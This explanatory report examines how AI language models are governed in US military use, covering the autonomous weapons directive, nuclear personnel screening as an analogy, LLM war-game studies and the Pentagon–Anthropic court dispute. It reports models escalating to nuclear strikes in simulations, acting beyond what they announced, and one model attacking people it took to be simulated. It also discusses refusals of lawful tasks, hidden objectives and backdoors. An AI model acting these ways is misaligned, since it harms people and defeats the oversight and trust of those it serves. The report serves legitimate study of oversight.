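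An adaptive enemy makes a clean test record less reassuring. Suppose a weapon fails in one in 1,000 of the situations it could meet. If situations arose at random, it would fail about once in 1,000 uses. But an enemy who can try out m different decoys or disguises will find a failure with probability

1 − (1 − 0.001)ᵐ

which is about 95% when m is 3,000. Having found one, the enemy can use it again. Random sampling therefore says little about how a weapon will do against someone who is looking for its weaknesses, and the directive is right to ask for opponents who fight back.

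Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three each time, but the third official may differ. The officials check the design, test results, operator training, monitoring plans and legal review. The deputy secretary can waive the senior officials' review in cases of urgent military need.

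Much military AI never reaches these officials:

| System | Does the directive apply? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that selects and attacks vehicles by itself | Yes | Yes, twice |
| Supervised defence of a ship against incoming missiles | Yes | No |
| Missile that homes in on a target an operator chose | Yes | No |
| Autonomous cyber weapon | No | No |
| Unarmed surveillance drone | No | No |
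| Planning software that is not part of a weapon | No | No |

Human Rights Watch (2023) called for more transparent reviews and noted that the directive also doesn't bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. Outsiders can't judge how strict the reviews are. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Legislative text catalogued by the Emerging Technology Observatory would at least require the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days.

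### Room for internal evidence

Several of the directive's provisions could cover activations, although it doesn't mention them. The relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and data that a weapon uses, so a reviewer could reasonably ask whether anyone had found an unexplained deception reading in a weapon's language model. The directive also defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still completing the mission. A reading therefore matters if it moves the estimated risk of such attacks past that level.

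The rule on "operating states" is a less obvious opening. After the first round of operational tests, the Pentagon's test director can order extra tests of how a weapon behaves in any new or revised state. The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", which evidently means a mode such as searching, tracking or attacking. A weapon with ten modes has at most 90 switches from one to another, and engineers can test them all.

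An emotion vector reading also reflects the status of a system, but nobody could test a language model under every combination of readings. Even if engineers recorded only whether each of Claude's 171 emotion vectors was high or low, there would be 2¹⁷¹ combinations, or about 3 × 10⁵¹. They would have to pick the few patterns that steering had shown to affect behaviour, then design trials likely to activate them strongly. For example, a targeting model that cut corners when it seemed to have no legitimate options left should be tested in an exercise with no lawful target.

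### The update ordered in 2026

The 2023 text may soon change. In June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it could have finished one.

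The memorandum requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as being able to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues chosen objectives. This definition comes unusually close to the subject of goal-like representations. But a developer could claim to have shaped a model's internal behaviour by training it and then testing its outputs. The memorandum doesn't require any measurement of the internals, although it orders standard methods for testing and verifying AI, which could include such a measurement.

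Agencies must also make sure that no company can materially modify a model they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help with a problem that hospitals and banks face, which is that a reading taken from one version of a model may not hold for the next.

Congress may write some of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June would codify the review process and specify parts of what human judgment requires, such as a way for operators to intervene. It would also require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and create a repository of failures and near misses. The draft would prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets. The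 test director's office, whose budget the Pentagon proposed cutting by two-thirds that year, would have to check that the weapons worked.

A repository of near misses would be especially useful here, because researchers can't calibrate a probe for rare failures without records of those failures and enough of the inputs to rerun the model.

### Planning and targeting software

The military's best-known use of language models is in software that helps people plan. In March 2026, Heather Roff, the main author of the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, described Palantir's Maven Smart System in WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails*. The system gathers satellite images, ship positions and intelligence reports and displays them for commanders. She said Anthropic's Claude had been part of it since 2024 or 2025, and that people used the system for planning and operations.

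Whether the directive covers such software depends on whether the software is part of a weapon system. The directive lists "cuing potential targets to operators" and ranking selected targets among the functions of semi-autonomous weapons. These functions need verification and realistic tests if they are part of a missile system. The directive doesn't apply if they run on a separate planning platform that doesn't count as a weapon system, even though the officer may see the same list and order the same strike. Just Security finds it unclear whether the directive would cover AI agents that propose courses of action, and recommends that the update settle this.

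The law of war still binds whoever orders the strike. The Pentagon's five AI principles, adopted in 2020, also apply. They cover all its AI and call for systems that are responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology ("traceable") and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways ("governable"). But the principles include no equivalent of the two senior reviews.

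A more detailed framework once prohibited some uses of AI and set minimum risk practices for others. It came with National Security Memorandum-25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum and the framework and ordered a replacement policy within 90 days. That policy is to be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies, which require testing and impact assessments for high-impact uses. The replacement matters more for language models than the weapons directive does, because the military mostly uses them for planning and analysis.

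Agencies could also consider evidence about a model's internal workings when they buy AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes that agencies prefer interpretable models for high-stakes work and count opacity against a bid. The memo concedes that this requires ranking models by interpretability, which is currently difficult. Without such a ranking, a buyer might favor the supplier with the most impressive explanations, whether or not those explanations predict anything.

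### How the military screens people who handle nuclear weapons

Military screening of people is older and focuses much more on inner states. Since the 1960s, the Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program has covered people who operate, maintain or guard US nuclear weapons. Under the Defense Department's manual for the program, a commander or other certifying official decides whether each person is reliable enough for the job.

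The process starts with a background investigation and a security clearance. The certifying official reviews the person's service record, and a medical professional examines their health records and tells the official about anything that might impair judgment. The official then interviews the person and explains the program's standards. Those who pass remain under continuous evaluation. Supervisors and colleagues must report worrying changes, clinicians must pass on relevant diagnoses and prescriptions, and the people themselves must report anything that might affect their reliability, such as a new medicine or a family crisis. The military also tests them for drugs.

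An official who doubts someone's reliability can suspend that person during an investigation and restore them later. Grounds for permanent removal include drug abuse, alcohol dependence, negligence, serious misconduct, and a physical or mental condition that makes the person unreliable. The official can act before anything has gone wrong, so a guard with severe depression may lose access to the weapons despite a perfect record.

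Little is known about how accurate these judgments are. In *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1991), Herbert Abrams, a Stanford physician, compiled figures showing that the program disqualified between 2.5% and 5% of certified people each year between 1975 and 1990. These figures don't show how often the program was wrong. Nobody knows whether the people it removed would have caused harm, and most of those who stayed worked under a rule that nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, which prevents harm whether or not the screening works.

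If serious misuse is rare, most removals must be false alarms. Suppose that ten of 100,000 certified people would do something catastrophic in a given year, and that the program removes 3,000 people, including nine of the ten. Only about one removal in 333 would prevent a catastrophe. The removals could still be worthwhile, because moving someone to another job does far less harm than the misuse of a nuclear weapon. The same reasoning led to holding back the army's hypothetical targeting model over a 15% chance of a flaw, but here the chance that a removed person would have done something catastrophic is only about 0.3%.

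Screening can miss what it wasn't designed to detect. In 2018, the Associated Press reported that the Air Force had disciplined 14 airmen over a drug ring at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, where some of those who guarded nuclear missiles had used LSD off duty. Routine drug tests would have missed the LSD because the Pentagon had stopped screening for it in 2006, after finding almost no positive samples. A probe trained on one type of deception can likewise miss other types.

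In the other case, the Air Force found in 2014 that dozens of missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to their monthly proficiency exams or had known about the sharing. Investigators discovered this by accident while looking into drug use. They concluded that commanders had put too much weight on perfect scores, which pushed officers who could have passed honestly into cheating. The officers had been through background checks, interviews and continuous evaluation, and their exam results looked excellent.

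### Whether the program is a precedent

The program assesses mental condition, but almost entirely from the outside. Its evidence is what people have done, what they say about themselves, and what doctors and colleagues have noticed. Most of this has some equivalent for a model:

| Evidence about a person | Nearest equivalent for a model | Weakness of the equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Service and medical records | Training records, past tests, incident reports | Developers may withhold them |
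| Interview | Questions about its goals and rules | Training shapes the answers |
| Observation by colleagues | Monitoring its outputs in use | Rare failures may give no outward warning |
| Self-report | Asking about its current state | Answers may only reflect the prompt |
| Urine test | Probe on its activations | No established link to failures in this use |

The urine test is the exception because it measures something inside the person, and the military acts on a confirmed positive even if the person's work is flawless. So the military doesn't object in principle to internal evidence. It accepts the urine test because laboratories know how often it errs, can confirm a positive with a second method, and have independent evidence of how the drugs affect judgment. Little of this exists so far for probes, at least for the finished systems an army would use.

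Outward signs are also more informative in people than in AI models. A doctor who diagnoses severe depression can use the histories of many patients to estimate what might happen next. Nobody has comparable histories for models with a high "desperate" reading, and the same reading can have different effects in different models.

The program is therefore a good precedent for taking evidence about a state into account before any failure has occurred, but a poor one for trusting a particular reading of that state. Its most transferable feature may be temporary suspension, which lets an official act on weak evidence without making a permanent decision. A commander who suspends one guard can call on another, but suspending a model removes every copy at once, so an army would need a second model ready. NSPM-11 directs agencies to buy from several vendors, mainly for other reasons, and this would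 make suspension easier.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how language models behave in international crises by having eight copies of the same model each govern an imaginary country. Over 14 simulated days, each copy chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran separate scenarios with a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm.

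They scored each action for escalation, with 4 points for posturing, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models tended to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict, and some built up arms even when the scenario started out neutral. Nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-4-Base launched them most often, and justified one by writing "We have it! Let's use it." The scores depend on the chosen weights, under which one nuclear strike counts as much as 15 acts of posturing. The models are all long out of date, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

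It had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared 214 national security experts with simulated teams in a crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on much of the general approach but differed on particular actions, and could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made little difference to its choices. A commander who described a cautious adviser to such a system might therefore not get more cautious advice.

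Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it announced. Accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen.

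At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. Full-scale nuclear war was much rarer. No model surrendered or made a real concession, though the available actions included several ways to do so. Claude's actions usually matched its announcements while the stakes were low, but went further than announced once the conflict grew serious.

The most useful result for testers is that GPT-5.2 behaved differently when games had a deadline. In open-ended games, it was restrained and lost. With a deadline, it escalated sharply as time ran out, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. There were only a few games in each condition, but the change is large. A tester who ran only the open-ended games would have called GPT-5.2 the safest of the three models.

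It is uncertain how well these results predict behaviour in real crises. If the games are treated as a random sample of what these models do in Payne's simulation, the 95% confidence interval for nuclear use runs from about 76% to nearly 100%. That interval covers only chance variation between games, not the possibility that the models treated the exercise as a game to win or that the scenarios pushed them towards force. The models might be more careful if they believed that real people would die. But Mythos 5 tried to attack real people whom it took to be simulated, so an army can't count on a model to distinguish between the two.

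These experiments recorded the models' choices and written reasoning, including about 780,000 words of reasoning in Payne's study, but didn't measure inner states. Written reasoning can suggest why a model escalated, but it may not reflect the model's activations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote calmly while researchers were amplifying its "desperate" vector. Payne couldn't have examined activations because all three of his models were closed.

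Researchers could repeat the deadline games with an open model and check whether some internal pattern rises as time runs out. If suppressing that pattern reduced escalation and suppressing a random one didn't, the pattern would be a candidate for a warning signal in long exercises. It might also help testers find other kinds of pressure with the same effect, such as the loss of an ally. But testers can find the effect of a deadline by setting one. The directive requires realistic tests against an adapting opponent, which describes this sort of trial fairly well, but the requirement doesn't apply to a separate model that advises a commander in a crisis.

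### The strike on a school in Minab

Harm from military AI may have much more ordinary causes than AI inner states. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and the Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its own findings to check these reports against.

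Palantir disputes that its software was at fault and says there is no evidence that it was, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Dario Amodei told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

No public account describes an inner state of the model as a cause. This is only weak evidence that none was involved, because no public account mentions anyone examining the model's activations. But the reported causes would be enough to explain what happened without an inner state. If a database still lists a building as military after it has become a school, a model with no hidden flaw can pass that error on to an officer.

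The pace of the strikes may have made errors harder to catch. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams can work at once, and planners may have chosen some targets long before, so we can't tell from this average how long anyone spent on the school. But the pace illustrates why a final human decision offers little protection unless the person making it has time to question what is on the screen.

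A hypothetical example can help set priorities. Suppose that five of 1,000 proposed targets rest on outdated records and that human review catches 60% of wrong targets, so two wrongful strikes go ahead. Checking the age of every record and allowing more time for review might raise the share caught to 90%, which would prevent an average of 1.5 of those two strikes. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the model has a hidden flaw that would add ten wrong targets. With the original review, that flaw adds an average of 0.04 wrongful strikes (0.01 × 10 × 0.4). The chance of the flaw existing would have to be 37.5% for it to add as many wrongful strikes, on average, as the better checks prevent.

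With these numbers, an army should fix its records and review first. Looking inside the model could even do harm if officers trusted the target list because the check found no problem, since the satellite images could still be out of date.

Investigators could still find out whether the model contributed, as long as the military kept the inputs. They could run it again with the same data, and then with an up-to-date image of the school. If the recommendation changed, the fault lay mainly in the data. If the original data already showed a school and the model recommended the strike anyway, the failure would resemble that of the triage model that missed emergencies described in its input, and investigators would have good reason to examine the model's activations.

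## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over Claude

In March 2026, while US forces were still using Claude in the war with Iran, Emil Michael said on television that the model's "soul" made it a danger to the military supply chain. Michael is the under secretary for research and engineering and runs the Pentagon's AI work. The dispute had started months earlier over a contract.

### From a contract to a designation

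US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the relationship as smooth at first. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

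Relations worsened after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. An Anthropic executive asked Palantir, whose software includes Claude, about the model's role in the raid. In an interview with Pirate Wires (2026), Michael said Anthropic had implied that it might withdraw its software if it disapproved of an operation. Anthropic called that account false and said it had discussed only routine technical matters.

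On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on the 26th. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth then announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. The government had never applied it to an American company, according to Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Michael defended the designation on CNBC three days later.

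### What Michael said, and where it came from

Gizmodo quotes Michael as saying in the interview that Anthropic's preferences were "baked into the model through its constitution, its soul, its policy preferences". He argued that they would "pollute the supply chain" and leave troops with ineffective weapons and body armour. In a rebuttal, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports that Michael also said Claude had been anxious the other day, and that Anthropic believed Claude had a 20% chance of being sentient. Marcus lists Michael's points without giving a transcript, so the exact wording of these two claims is less certain.

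Each claim has a traceable source, but each changed on the way:

| Claim | Likely source | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude has a soul | "Soul overview", the name of a document that guides Claude's behaviour | The name of a document became a property of the model |
| Claude has a constitution that is not the US Constitution | The same document, which Anthropic published in full in January 2026 as Claude's constitution | Nothing, though the word suggests a rival legal authority |
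| Claude was anxious | Dario Amodei's remarks about an "anxiety neuron" | A pattern linked to a concept became a feeling |
| Anthropic puts the chance of sentience at 20% | An estimate of 15% to 20% that Claude Opus 4.6 gave for itself | The model's answer became the company's belief |

*Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the constitution suggests Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status". But Michael's complaint about policy preferences was about the document's effect on Claude's behaviour, which would be the same whatever Anthropic called the document.

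The remarks about anxiety come from an interview Amodei gave to Ross Douthat of the New York Times in February. Fox News quotes him as saying that researchers had found activations associated with anxiety, which appeared both when a character in a text was anxious and when the model was in a situation that might make a person anxious. Polymarket, a prediction market, then posted on X that Claude had "begun showing symptoms of anxiety".

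Marcus objects that Claude had only *said* it was anxious. If Amodei's remarks were the source, this objection is not quite right, because Amodei was describing internal evidence. But he gave no figure for the pattern's strength and no evidence that it made the model less reliable. Anthropic's experiments on emotion vectors, which tested effects on behaviour, came out a month after Michael's interview.

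The 20% figure comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report Anthropic published with the model. According to the card, Claude gave itself a 15% to 20% chance of being conscious "under a variety of prompting conditions". Landymore's *Laud the Claude* describes how Douthat raised the card in the interview. According to Marcus, Amodei declined to take the numbers seriously. Amodei answered, "We don't know if the models are conscious", and added that the company wasn't sure what it would mean for a model to be conscious.

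### Why neither statement is a measurement

A thermometer is useful because its reading changes with the temperature. For a model's estimate of its own consciousness to be useful in the same way, conscious models would have to give that answer more or less often than other models do. Let C mean that the model is conscious and R that it reports a 15% to 20% chance of being so. Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, gives

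P(C | R) / P(not C | R) = [P(R | C) / P(R | not C)] × [P(C) / P(not C)]

If a model with no experience would give the same answer as often as a model with experience, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the answer is not evidence either way. Nobody can estimate that ratio, because there are no models already known to be conscious or not conscious to test it on.

There are good reasons to think the ratio is close to 1. Language models learn from text by people, who describe themselves as conscious, and Marcus points out that chatbots have also claimed to have children. Anthropic's constitution may influence the answer too, since a model that has learned from a document describing its consciousness as uncertain might well say the same when asked. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's competing AI business, called the constitution's language about Claude's possible inner states "really, really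 dangerous", according to eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’*. Part of his concern is that such language could encourage the model and its users to treat its replies as evidence of something humanlike.

Amodei said that the company doesn't know, so his statement isn't a measurement either. It would have been equally true if the chance were one in a million or nine in ten.

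Even if the 20% estimate were sound, it would matter to a commander only if conscious models failed more often than others. Neither Gizmodo nor Marcus reports that Michael offered evidence that they do.

Marcus mainly objects that none of this is specific to Claude. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, then a Google engineer, claimed that the company's LaMDA model was sentient, and anyone who trusts what models say about themselves could make the same claim about any of them. OpenAI's models have guardrails too, and all language models hallucinate. Marcus concludes that either all of them are supply-chain risks or none is. This argument is convincing for sentience, since nobody has a test that separates Claude from its rivals. It goes too far for refusals and hallucinations, because models refuse and hallucinate at different rates, which the Pentagon could measure.

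### Four separate concerns

Michael's remarks combined several worries, which call for different evidence:

| Concern | Evidence that bears on military reliability | Can behavioural testing supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude has feelings | Whether an affect-like pattern raises the failure rate on military tasks | It can measure failures under pressure, but not whether the model feels anything |
| Its trained values make it refuse orders | Refusal rates on realistic tasks, compared with rival models | Largely, unless the model behaves differently in tests |
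| Anthropic could change the model | Who can alter the deployed weights, and what changed in each new version | Only in part, because a deliberately hidden change might not show |
| The contract forbids some lawful uses | The contract's text, how the supplier has enforced it, and what alternatives exist | No |

The second concern is the easiest to test. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the commercial version instead of Claude Gov, the version for national security users, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon could look for similar refusals by giving Claude representative planning tasks. If Claude refused none of 3,000 tasks, its refusal rate would be below 0.1% at the 95% confidence level.

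The vendor's power to change the model is a more serious worry. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael, on a podcast in early March, described a rogue developer who could "poison the model", for example by training it to hallucinate on purpose. In court, Anthropic produced evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and the government did not contradict this. The military could check that the deployed weights had not changed by comparing their checksums, which are short codes computed from a file that differ if any part of the file changes. But a checksum can't show whether a new version is safe. Each new version has to pass tests by the Pentagon and outside cloud providers, and a supplier who wanted to hide a flaw would design the flaw to get past those tests.

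Internal evidence could help most when testers check a new version of a model. Testers with access to the weights could compare its internals with the previous version's and look for changes the supplier had not explained. In Anthropic's auditing game, teams with the weights and training data found a planted objective, while the team without them did not. Such checks would be just as useful for other companies' models.

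Contract limits have nothing to do with the model's internals, and Michael's case against them was practical. He told Pirate Wires that he had found 25 pages of prohibited uses, including planning strikes with missiles or bombs, and that he couldn't predict every exception a department of three million people might need. He gave the example of a hypersonic missile attack that left 90 seconds to respond. By his account, Anthropic said an exception might be possible but that he should call each time he needed one. An Anthropic spokesman called a similar account "patently false" and said every draft contract had allowed missile defence (Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*).

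Anthropic's position was also partly practical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake might be. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. The company could not see the military's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing its terms, so a breach would have led to a contract dispute rather than a sudden shutdown.

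The disagreement was about who should decide how the military uses a model, so no test of Claude could have settled it. A test also wouldn't show whether a supplier might withdraw. Having a second supplier protects against that, and Michael said he wanted several for this reason. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 2% chance of withdrawing in a given year. If those chances are independent, the military has a 0.04% chance of losing both that year. If it excludes one, its chance of being left with neither rises to 2%.

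The government's best argument connects the last three concerns. The company that objects to certain uses also trains the next version of the model, so it could train that version to refuse them. A military buyer could reasonably worry about this whether or not Claude has a soul or feelings, but would need some reason to think that a company that had stated its objections openly would then act on them in secret.

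### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so two courts reviewed the decision.

District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The law before her covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage or subversion. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also pointed to conduct that didn't fit a real fear of sabotage, such as Michael's email to Amodei about the contract on 4 March, the day after the designation, which said "I think we are very close here". Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

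The government's supporters thought the judge had given too little weight to operational needs. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, pointed to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September, upholding the designation by two votes to one. It was reviewing the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The majority held that the law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even with good intentions, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges answered the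 argument that Anthropic has no remote switch by saying that it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever.

The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read "manipulate" as requiring deception and warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

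Only the designation under the 2018 law therefore remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it.

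### Inner states in the official record

The official case for the designation did not depend on Claude's feelings or consciousness. Lin's order identifies a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, ten days before the CNBC interview, as the only analysis behind the designation. According to the order, Michael cited Anthropic's contract terms, its statements to the press, its questions about the use of its technology, and the chance that it might disable or alter the model. The D.C. Circuit's account of the government's reasons doesn't mention feelings or consciousness either. The record included Amodei's February interview with the New York Times, but Lin cites it only for what he said about surveillance and weapons.

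The memo came closest to discussing inner states when Michael called Claude a "black box" that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". A hidden bias could be a goal-like representation. Two of the appeals judges expressed a similar worry in May, when Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. So uncertainty about Claude's internals had some influence on the case, though nobody presented a measurement of them.

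The government also never explained why its own tests, which give each new model prompts that resemble real military work, were not enough. Lin noted that it had introduced no evidence that the tests would miss vulnerabilities added by Anthropic. Research on hidden objectives could have supported the government on this point, but it would have counted equally against every supplier, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

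### What a fair claim would have needed

Michael's claim about sentience included a number, but no valid measure supported it. He gave no threshold, so nobody could say whether 5% would have been acceptable or 40% disqualifying, and he did not compare Claude with the models that would replace it. Without these, an official can cite the same uncertainty to exclude any supplier, or ignore it for a favoured one.

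A claim about refusals could have met all three requirements. Suppose the Pentagon had set a maximum refusal rate of 0.1% on lawful planning tasks in advance, and had then given the same 3,000 tasks to Claude and a rival. If Claude had refused 12 (0.4%) and the rival 15 (0.5%), both would have failed, and the results would not have justified excluding only Claude. If the rival had refused none, the Pentagon would have had a good reason to prefer it.

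An internal reading could meet the same requirements, but it would take more work. Officials would have to apply the same method to each supplier's model and show that a high reading predicted failures on military tasks. They would also have to set the limit before they knew which company's model exceeded it.
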